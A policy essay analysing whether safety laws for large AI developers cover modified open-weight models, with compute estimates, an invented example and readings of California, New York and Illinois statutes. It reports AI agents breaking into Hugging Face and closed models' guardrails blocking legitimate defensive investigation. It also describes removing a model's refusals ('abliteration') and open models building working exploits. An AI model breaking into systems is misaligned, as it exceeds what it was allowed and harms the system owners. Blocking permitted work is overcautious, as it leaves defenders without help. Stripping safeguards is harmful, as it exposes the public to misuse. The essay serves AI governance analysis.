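# Whether safety standards for large AI developers reach modified open-weight models

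## Open weights, modified copies and three meanings of "reach"

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen models and DeepSeek's R1. People often change these models, for example to suit a hospital or a regional language, or to make them run on a smaller computer. Many then publish the result, and other people change it again.

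Laws on advanced AI in the United States and the European Union place their heaviest safety duties on organizations that train very large models. Most people who modify a published model fall far below the size thresholds for those duties. How much of the protection carries over to a modified copy depends partly on how it was changed and partly on what it means for a rule or safeguard to "reach" it.

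### Weights and what publishing them allows

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) arranges the ways of releasing a model on a scale. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, people can use it through an app, send it requests from their own software, or fine-tune it through the company's service. At the open end, the developer publishes the weights, training data and code. An open-weight model falls between these ends. Its developer publishes the weights but usually withholds the data and training code, so anyone who modifies the model has only a partial record of how it was made.

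Publishing the weights also ends most of the developer's control. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can watch for misuse, close accounts and correct a fault for every user at once. Bengio and colleagues point out that a hosting site can take down an open-weight model, which puts off many casual users. But anybody who kept a copy can still post it elsewhere, and the developer cannot make users install a corrected version. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared an open-weight model to a helper that "you just get to take home", in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

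Some safeguards against harmful use are separate programs that check requests and answers on the company's computers. These programs either do not come with the weights or come as an extra that the user can leave out. Other safeguards are part of the weights, so they come with the download. For example, a developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, or may remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it.

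### The common changes

A derivative is a model made by altering another model's weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, similarly counts a model as derived if its maker further trained existing weights, compressed them or merged them with others. Copying only the architecture or code does not count. By the same test, a new model trained on another model's answers is not a derivative, since it inherits no weights.

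Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on far less data than the original training used. The modifier may adjust all the weights, or leave them unchanged and train a small add-on, called an adapter, that works only with the original model. Most generative models on Hugging Face rely on adapters, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025).

Further training can also be very large. Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a long additional phase of training, mostly on code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks successfully. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that, according to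 a Cursor vice-president, only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model went into the base. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that the successor starts from the same base and puts its share of additional training at 85%. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that a company modifying an open-weight model can do most of the training itself.

Merging combines several models into one, typically by averaging their parameters, as *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) explains. It needs little or no further training. A merged model's weights may reflect changes by several modifiers, as well as several sets of safety training from the models they modified.

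Compression, or quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, ideally with little change in its behaviour. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about one at 8 bits.

Finally, some modifiers change a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, which is often called "abliteration". CBS News found that a Hugging Face search for "abliterated" returns more than 8,000 models. This number is only a rough guide, because several entries may be the same model in different sizes, a label does not prove that the change worked, and the search misses models given other names.

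Modified models can be modified again. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the recorded family links among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One base model from IBM had 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, five as fine-tunes and thirteen as compressed versions. The other 128 descended from somebody else's copy. The researchers picked this single family as an illustration, but it shows how quickly the original developer can lose direct connection with the people changing its model.

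### From the original developer to the user

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes the AI value chain, the series of organizations a model passes through on its way to users. Cloud companies and data suppliers provide what the original developer needs for training. The developer then offers the model directly or through a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where people share models. Downstream developers, here called modifiers, adapt the model, and app stores and similar platforms carry the resulting products to users. One organization can play several of these roles. For example, OpenAI trains models and runs a store for applications based on them.

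Open weights complicate this chain in two ways. Modified models often go back to the hub, where others modify them again. There are also redistributors, who republish a model or a modified copy with or without further changes. Williams and colleagues give redistributors no separate place in the chain. Their definition of a downstream developer also includes people who build software around a model without changing its weights, whom the definition needed here does not have to cover.

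The people and organizations that modify open-weight models range from individuals and university researchers to multinational companies, and some intend harm. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and others in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of what the model's original training cost.

Much of what modifiers do is useful work that the original developer would be unlikely to do, since it rarely has the staff or sector knowledge to adapt a model for every profession. Bengio and colleagues mention versions for minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking, and add that people can keep sensitive data private by running a model on their own machines. Open weights also let outside researchers look for flaws and test remedies. CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate,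 because the guardrails on leading closed models misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it.

Williams and colleagues wrote that verified cases of harm from modified models were "surprisingly scarce" at the time. They suggest this is partly because reports of misuse seldom record whether anyone had altered the underlying model.

### How to estimate training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. Several laws use a compute threshold, an amount above which a duty applies. Developers do not always publish the figure, but for large language models a short formula gives a good approximation:

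training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. The model takes about two to make a prediction, and the training process takes about four more to work backwards through the model and find how each weight should change. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) applies the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

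Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that only these active parameters count towards training compute. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, so an estimate based on the full number would be more than thirty times too high. If a model's design is secret, one can instead estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. The Commission accepts any method that the provider judges accurate to within 30%.

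The same formula works for further training, with the new tokens in place of the old ones. Every derivative therefore has two compute figures, one for the modifier's training alone and one that also includes the training of the base model. Which figure is used can determine whether a modifier crosses a legal threshold.

### An invented example

A hypothetical company with annual revenue above $500 million trains a language model with one trillion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens, trains it to refuse dangerous requests, and publishes the weights. The training takes 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13, or 3 × 10^26, FLOP. Four other parties then work on copies of the model.

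| Who | What they do | New training tokens | Added compute (FLOP) | Compared with the original training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical software firm | Fine-tunes the model on clinical text | 170 million | About 10^21 | About one part in 300,000 |
| Funded laboratory | Trains the model much further | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 40% |
| Anonymous person | Removes the refusals | Very few | About 10^19 | About one part in 30 million |
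| Redistributor | Compresses the anonymous person's copy and reposts it | None | Close to none | Close to none |

The laboratory's 40% is modest beside Cursor's reported share, which amounts to about three times the compute of the base, so the example is less far-fetched than it may look. The table also shows a problem with any rule based on compute. The anonymous person's change has the most obvious effect on safety, yet it uses about a hundredth of the compute that the medical firm needs for a harmless product. Counting the original training as well creates the opposite problem, because all four copies then come out at 3 × 10^26 FLOP or more, including the one that helps doctors write their notes.

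### Legal, technical and practical reach

A rule has legal reach over a copy if the person who modified the copy owes a duty under that rule. A safeguard has technical reach if it survives in the copy. Practical reach means that someone, such as a regulator, the original developer or a hub, can detect and act on a breach of a law, a licence or a hub's terms of service. In the example, each kind of reach can exist without the other two.

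Suppose a legislature forbids anyone to publish a model with its refusals removed. The rule has legal reach because it binds even someone who publishes such a copy anonymously. But the copy still lacks the refusals, and no authority knows whom to prosecute.

The medical firm could be in the opposite position. If the original developer also left detailed material on dangerous pathogens out of the training data, and the firm's clinical text doesn't put it back, the firm's copy will still lack that knowledge, which is technical reach. But the firm may be much too small to owe any duty, and if the copy runs only on hospital computers, outsiders can't inspect it.

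The redistributor in a country where no law covers reposting is a case of practical reach alone. The redistributor owes no legal duty, and the compressed copy has no refusals. But the copy is on a public hub whose terms forbid it, and its name labels it as having no refusals, so staff can find the page with a simple search and delete it. This remedy is limited because it doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

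A regulator could probably find the funded laboratory and might be able to bind it, because it has an address, investors and a training run large enough for a legislature to notice. It is much less certain that the model's original refusals would last through 20 trillion tokens of new training.

A legislature can extend legal reach by rewriting a definition. It has less influence over technical reach, which depends on how the developer built the safeguard and what the modifier did to it. Practical reach depends heavily on records, which are poor. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* reports that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face named their parent model, at a time when users were adding more than 100,000 models a month. Some of the rest will have no parent to name, but even a well-known company may leave one out. eWeek reported that Cursor confirmed Composer 2 was built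 on Kimi K2.5 after users had spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company for an explanation.

The weights can supply some of the missing evidence. *Witness Overlap* (2026) presents a method for determining which model in a family descends from which. In one test, the researchers compressed every model in three families to 8 bits per weight. The method still identified the root of each family and the direction of all 37 parent–child links when it used every available reference model. With a single reference model, it got 93% to 97% of the directions right, depending on the measure. It also usually recognized a merged copy as a descendant of the family's root, though this test did not recover which models had been merged. An investigator needs the weights in a comparable format, so the method can't be used on a modified model that a company keeps on its own servers. For a copy on a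 public hub, it could link the redistributor's version to the original developer's model, but it could not identify the person who removed the refusals.

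## Why safety laws bind only large developers

The argument for placing the heaviest safety duties only on large developers has four premises:

1. The gravest risks come from the most capable models.
2. Only well-funded companies can build those models.
3. Rules for those companies also govern the models that descend from theirs.
4. Wider coverage would cost small actors more than it would save.

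If all four hold, a legislature can leave the medical firm, the anonymous person and the redistributor in the invented example unregulated, because the duties on the original developer already deal with the danger in their copies.

### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, defend a version of this limit. They want the main safety rules for "frontier" AI, the most advanced systems of the day, to depend on a company's characteristics rather than on its models or their uses. In their sample wording, the rules apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion (an illustrative figure) on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties could range from publishing safety information to inspections like those at nuclear power plants. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no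 position on how strict the duties should be.

They object to rules triggered by a model's properties because those properties date quickly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That same month OpenAI released o1, which does better on many tasks when it has more time to compute an answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly fell below that threshold. Compute is also hard to count. A regulator would have to decide whether to include failed training runs, or the computing used to generate artificial training data, and companies would favour whichever answer kept them under the threshold.

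Some dangers come from how a company operates rather than from any single model. A company might let a foreign state steal a research secret, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It can also be unclear when a fine-tuned or merged model counts as a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the company report regularly on dangerous capabilities in anything it trains, stores or deploys, so that nobody has to decide which models are new. This works for a company's changes to its own models, but when an outsider changes a published model, the regulated company may not know that the new version exists.

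Rules on uses place responsibility on users, who will rarely be able to tell whether a model acquired a tendency to deceive during training. These rules also burden many more people. Under HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm chose who saw the advertisement.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. American law regulates many financial firms as institutions because a bank's failure can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. It regulates drugs product by product because a pill seldom becomes riskier through anything its maker does after it leaves the factory. An open-weight model fits neither case well, because it leaves the developer's control as a pill does, but the people who receive it can change it and pass it on.

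The two writers concede that their approach would cover too little if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They would still want special rules for the leading companies, but they admit that for everything else "we do not have any very good answer". They doubt that restrictions on using or possessing powerful models would work without close international coordination, and they worry that such restrictions would limit personal liberty. Their firmest suggestion is to invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

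### What each test of size leaves out

Safety laws define "large" in different ways. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that California's 2025 law defines a frontier model by its training compute and imposes some duties only on developers with high revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, used a developer's spending on compute as a test of size.

| Test | Example | Who can fall outside it |
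|---|---|---|
| Revenue | More than $500 million a year (SB 53) | Well-funded laboratories with few sales, non-profit and state-backed developers |
| Training compute | More than 10^26 FLOP (SB 53) | Developers who get strong results from less training, or from more computing at the time of use |
| Spending | $100 million on compute (RAISE as first passed), or $1 billion on research and development (Ball and Ramakrishnan's example) | Developers who work cheaply, for instance by starting from somebody else's weights |
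| Measured capability | A dangerous result in a safety test | Developers whose models nobody has tested, or has tested only before a later improvement |

SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers that meet both its compute test and its revenue test. The funded laboratory in the invented example does enough training of its own to meet the compute test, but it would escape those duties if it relied on investors' money and sold little. A company might try to avoid a spending test by dividing its budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts to be able to handle this, since banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one.

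The compute test has left out some very capable open-weight models. In a table accompanying its May 2026 comparison of open and closed models, Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5 and 4.2 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3.2, about 6% and 4% of California's threshold. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index of general capability. GPT-5, which came out about six months earlier, scored 150 with an estimated eleven times as much compute. Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative and gives no compute figure for several newer open models, some of which may be much larger.

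Measured capability is closest to what legislators worry about, and a test based on it could apply to a small developer with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts still disagree about what to measure, and that companies would have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding them brought the company under the law. They do not rule out a cautiously drafted rule on clearly dangerous capabilities. Even that rule would not easily distinguish the anonymous person from the medical firm, because both hold copies of the same capable model.

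### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are months behind the most capable models. A longer lag would make it easier to defend the premise that the gravest risks come from the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives newer figures, using a different index and counting the days since a closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Part of such a lag is time that has passed since the open model's release, as Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights a month earlier.

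The lag in hacking ability looks longer. The UK's AI Security Institute compared models on 70 short tasks and in simulated attacks on computer networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's own measure. The methods differ, so the two results don't show that the lag grew over the summer.

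The strongest models at any given time are therefore closed. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. But a model doesn't become less dangerous when a better one appears. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before the fixes reached users.

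Supporters of the size limit can reply that a delay of a few months is worth having. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for people who protect computer systems. Anthropic, for example, first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports that these defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. It adds that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This does not mean the two models are equal, but it suggests how short the preparation time can be.

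Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, because their developers are finding it harder to rent advanced chips and to train on the answers of closed American models. A nine-month lag would still only postpone the problem. The reasoning for binding only large developers is strongest for dangers that appear first in the newest systems, including those that arise inside the companies building them. It gives much less reason to ignore a harmful capability that open-weight models already have.

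### Cheap improvements after training

The lag does not show that small actors can build leading models, since Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon are all substantial companies. How much someone can add to a finished model for little money is a harder test of the premise about well-funded builders.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures such improvements by their "compute-equivalent gain". This is the training compute an unimproved model would need to match the improved model's score, divided by the compute originally used to train the improved model. Most of the techniques reviewed had a gain above 5, and some above 20, for the very small training costs already mentioned.

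In one example, researchers trained a checker to choose the best of 100 answers to a math word problem. With the checker, a 6-billion-parameter model did better than a 175-billion-parameter model that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. Training the checker took about 0.05% of the smaller model's original training compute, but answering each question then took about 200 times as much compute as before.

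These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they warn that researchers may choose benchmarks that make a new technique look better than it is. Many of the gains were also narrow. For example, teaching a model to use a calculator improves its arithmetic but little else.

In a more recent case, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by keeping the base model of GLM-5.2 and expanding the training that came after it. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, the score on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. These figures show how much capability later training can add, but not that it is cheap, since Z.ai is a large company and increased its computing to do it.

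That supports one defense of the size limit, which is that major improvements still take money. A second is that larger models often gain more from the same technique, as Davidson and colleagues note, so whoever has the strongest base model tends to stay ahead. Both defenses concern who can lead the field, but someone modifying a published model doesn't have to lead it, or to pay for the original training, because the model comes with the results of that spending. Davidson and colleagues concluded that rules aimed at large training runs would miss cheap improvements, and that governance should extend to them.

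### Small actors' costs and large laboratories' interests

One argument against wider coverage is that no regulator could read a safety report on every model that users upload to Hugging Face. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that officials with technical knowledge are scarce and should spend their time on the companies where the risk is greatest. They also expect a high spending threshold to protect start-ups and reduce pressure towards market concentration.

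The cost of wider coverage depends on the duty. An annual safety report could be a serious expense for the medical firm, whereas a ban on publishing models that don't refuse harmful requests would cost it almost nothing. Cost is therefore a good argument against giving everyone who modifies a model the duties of a large developer, but a weaker one against a narrow rule such as that ban.

Critics see a commercial motive behind calls for tighter rules on open-weight models. Open-weight models are often cheaper to use, and in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the tasks that took Anthropic's annualized revenue past $65 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic both warned US policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, according to *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* in Tom's Hardware.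 Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told the site that governments should not let the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, found the timing of the companies' calls to slow frontier development "very suspicious".

Both critics also think the companies' safety worries are sincere. The laboratories do not always take the same side, either. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese trade-press article, describes a July 2026 industry letter against restricting open models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not sign at first, but Google and OpenAI signed the next day. The letter's supporters have interests too. Nvidia, whose chief executive published the letter, sells the chips that run these models.

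A commercial motive is a reason to check a company's claims against evidence from people who don't sell models. AISI, a public body, agrees that publishing a dangerous model creates a lasting risk of misuse, though it also says open weights have real benefits. Suspicion of a commercial motive doesn't fit the size limit very well, because the limit puts the heaviest duties on the large laboratories and spares most of their smaller competitors. It is more relevant to proposals that would extend duties to open-weight developers and modifiers.

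### The premise about descendants

Whether safety standards reach modified copies depends on the third premise, that rules for large companies also govern models derived from theirs. If this premise is true, the weaknesses in the others matter less. An open-weight model may be dangerous while some way behind the frontier, and a modifier may improve it cheaply, but the copy would still have the protection that the law required of the original developer. If the premise is false, even a perfect rule for large companies would not cover the copies. Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating those companies would still hold, since it rests mainly on risks inside the companies.

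Defenders of laws that bind only large developers can point out that the original developer acts first, deciding whether to publish the weights and what to remove from the training data, and that these decisions affect every copy. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers allow for later improvements by restricting a model before its test results reach the level considered dangerous. A law could require this safety margin before publication. The margin would work only to the extent that the developer could foresee what others might do with the model, and only if the model's safeguards lasted.

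For a modified model to inherit any protection, the safety duty must also apply to the original developer. By Epoch's estimates, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 used too little compute to count as frontier models under California's law, so their derivatives inherited no protection from it. Voluntary schemes can have a similar gap. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August 2026 that a White House framework for reviewing cyber risk covered certain closed frontier models but apparently no open ones.

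## Modified models under US state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a safety law for developers of the most advanced models. All three laws use the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Their definitions have no separate category for a model modified by an outsider, so whether a modifier has any duties depends on how the general definitions count computing power and revenue.

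### How California counts training compute

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with companies under common control, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

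The compute total covers the original training run, plus any reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or similarly significant changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The clause does not specify who must have carried out the original run, so a modifier could either add its own training compute to the base model's total (the inherited-compute reading) or count only its own (the own-compute reading).

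The inherited-compute reading has some support in the text. The clause refers to "a" preceding model, which could be anyone's, and SB 53 requires a liberal interpretation that serves its purposes.

The own-compute reading has more support. SB 53 imposes duties only on frontier developers, and the definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". The medical firm in the invented example used about 10^21 FLOP, regardless of how much the original developer had used. On this reading, the counting clause still prevents a company from staying under the threshold by splitting its own training into a base model and several later stages. The findings at the start of the bill also fit this reading, because the legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" and accepted that their models might one day need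 further legislation. A supporter of the inherited-compute reading could reply that the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the counting clause, so the base model's compute counts.

Published summaries of the law leave unclear whose compute counts. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) includes modifications "applied to the model" but omits the law's reference to the developer applying them. The Future of Privacy Forum refers to "cumulative compute" without specifying whose. A small company relying on either summary could easily conclude that it inherits the base model's total.

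Both readings have problems. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and an unconnected company trains it further with 4 × 10^25. The finished model has had 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP of training, but on the own-compute reading neither company is a frontier developer. The inherited-compute reading covers the second company, but the clause has no rule for a model merged from two others, and adding their totals would count the training of a shared base model twice.

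California could clarify the wording. The California Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. It has to consider whether people can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. The first consideration favours the own-compute reading, since a modifier knows its own plans but may be unable to find out how much compute went into the base model. The second favours the inherited-compute reading, since an outsider who knows that the base is a frontier model would know that its derivatives are too, whereas the modifier's own computing is usually private.

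The department can only advise. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the bill covered. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the removal of that power and the increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million among several changes that narrowed the bill.

### The invented example under both readings

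The table applies the two readings to the original developer and to the four parties that worked on copies of its model.

| Who | Own compute (FLOP) | With inherited compute | Own-compute reading | Inherited-compute reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Medical software firm | About 10^21 | About 3 × 10^26 | No duties | Frontier developer |
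| Funded laboratory | 1.2 × 10^26 | 4.2 × 10^26 | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Anonymous person | About 10^19 | About 3 × 10^26 | No duties | Frontier developer |
| Redistributor | Close to none | About 3 × 10^26 | No duties | Probably no duties |

The redistributor is probably not covered under either reading, because a frontier developer must have trained a model and compressing one need not involve any training. Someone who removed a model's refusals by editing the weights directly could be excluded for the same reason. If the medical firm has narrowed the model to clinical notes, it can instead argue that its copy is no longer designed for general output and so is not a foundation model.

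Under the revenue test, the original developer is a large frontier developer. The anonymous person is not, and neither is the laboratory if its revenue is low. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must still publish a short report when it deploys a model, report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers. But the civil penalties in SB 53, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers, so the attorney general could not fine a low-revenue laboratory under this law for failing to publish its report.

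The choice of reading matters most for a large company whose main business isn't AI. Suppose a hospital group with annual revenue of $2 billion fine-tunes the same model on the same clinical text as the medical firm. It would have no obligations under the own-compute reading, but about 10^21 FLOP of training could make it a large frontier developer under the inherited-compute reading. It would then have to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, review the plan every year, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from its internal use of the model. This seems a strange result for a law meant for companies at the frontier, and it's another reason to prefer the own-compute reading.

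Composer 2.5, the largest modification described so far, falls outside SB 53 even if the training compute of its base model, Kimi K2.5, is counted. Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 and Cursor's figure for its own share of the training together suggest a total of about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half the threshold.

### When a stranger modifies the model

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, which fits the publication of weights well. The report must include the developer's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general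 restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results.

This duty falls on whoever deploys the modified version. When someone else alters a published model and posts the result, that person deploys it, and the original developer has nothing new to report. The report is due no later than deployment, and a developer cannot describe a version that does not yet exist, so publishing the original weights should not count as making later versions available. If the original developer offered the altered version on its own service, it would be deploying a modified model itself, and the duty would apply to it.

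SB 53 does not define "substantially". Each large frontier developer explains in its risk plan how it decides when its models have changed enough to need a new report. The funded laboratory is not required to have such a plan, so it would have to make that decision without a written test.

Even where the duty applies, it requires only disclosure. If the anonymous person were a frontier developer, they could comply by posting a contact address and noting that the copy has no restrictions on use. SB 53 does not prohibit publishing a model with its refusals removed.

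SB 53 may have more influence on modified copies before the original developer releases the weights. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers foreseeable risks from deploying a model, and deployment includes making the model available for modification. A large frontier developer that ignored obvious ways of altering its model would therefore have trouble claiming that it had assessed those risks properly. The law does not expressly require tests on altered copies, but it does require the company to describe its approach and follow it. If a company's plan promises to test a model by fine-tuning it for harmful tasks before publication, and the company skips the test, the attorney general can seek a penalty, whereas a company that never made the promise has broken no explicit rule.

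After release, the original developer's duties are weaker still. The required security practices cover only unreleased weights. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident involving one of "its frontier models" within 15 days of discovering it, but the law doesn't specify whether a version modified by someone else counts as one. Reportable incidents include unauthorized modification of weights that leads to death or injury, but changes to an open-weight model would rarely qualify, since the licence normally permits them. A more general category, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, fits better.

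### New York's abandoned rule on distilled models

New York's RAISE Act originally had a wider definition of a frontier model. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the version signed in December 2025 included models made by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model, if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing. Distillation means using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The rule would have covered some developers whose models contained none of the frontier model's weights, but not an ordinary fine-tuned copy, which is the same size as the original.

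That version never took effect. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes a compromise between Governor Kathy Hochul and the bill's sponsor, after Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

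The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no distillation rule. It repeats California's counting clause and its reference to computing that "the person has used", so the argument for the own-compute reading is equally strong in New York. It also has California's revenue threshold and duty to report on substantially modified models.

Some of the differences affect people who modify models. New York exempts its accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models. The state's definition of a "person" includes a group acting in concert, so a regulator might add together the computing used by people who train a model jointly. This would not apply to a chain of strangers who each alter the previous person's copy.

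New York also lets a state office make rules to carry out the law. The office could try to settle how to count a modifier's compute without waiting for the legislature, which California's Department of Technology cannot do.

Under another provision, a large frontier developer accused over a catastrophic harm may still argue that another person was responsible. An original developer could use this to blame whoever removed the model's refusals. The provision does not give the developer immunity or make the modifier a frontier developer.

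### The clause that Illinois left out

Illinois came closest to directly addressing whether the standards reach modified models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 19 May, had two sentences on the subject. Under the first, the person who originally trained a frontier model would not be the "frontier developer" when an unaffiliated person created a modified or derivative version. Under the second, the unaffiliated person would be the frontier developer of that version only if they met the definition with respect to it.

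The Senate passed the bill on 21 May and the governor signed it on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Neither sentence is in the Illinois General Assembly's text of the bill as the Senate passed it, or in the final law. Their absence is weak evidence of what legislators wanted, because legislators may have rejected the idea or thought the general definitions already led to the same result.

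The first sentence would have confirmed that original developers are not responsible for versions made by unrelated parties. The second would have settled less, because whether the modifier met the definition would still have depended on whose compute counts. The final wording makes that question harder to answer in Illinois than elsewhere. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the counting clause. This phrase still suggests that the person who trains the model must use that much computing power, but it lacks California's wording about the person's own use, so the inherited-compute reading is easier to defend in Illinois. The Act's definitions have no rule on distilled models either.

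Illinois is also the only one of the three states to require independent audits. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has met the law's requirements on risk plans and transparency reports. The auditor examines the company, so it would not normally inspect copies made by others. But it could discover that the company had skipped tests its own plan required on altered versions. As in California, the civil penalties apply to large frontier developers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

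### What SB 1047 would have required

California's legislature had passed explicit rules on derivative models two years earlier in SB 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it a stricter version of SB 53.

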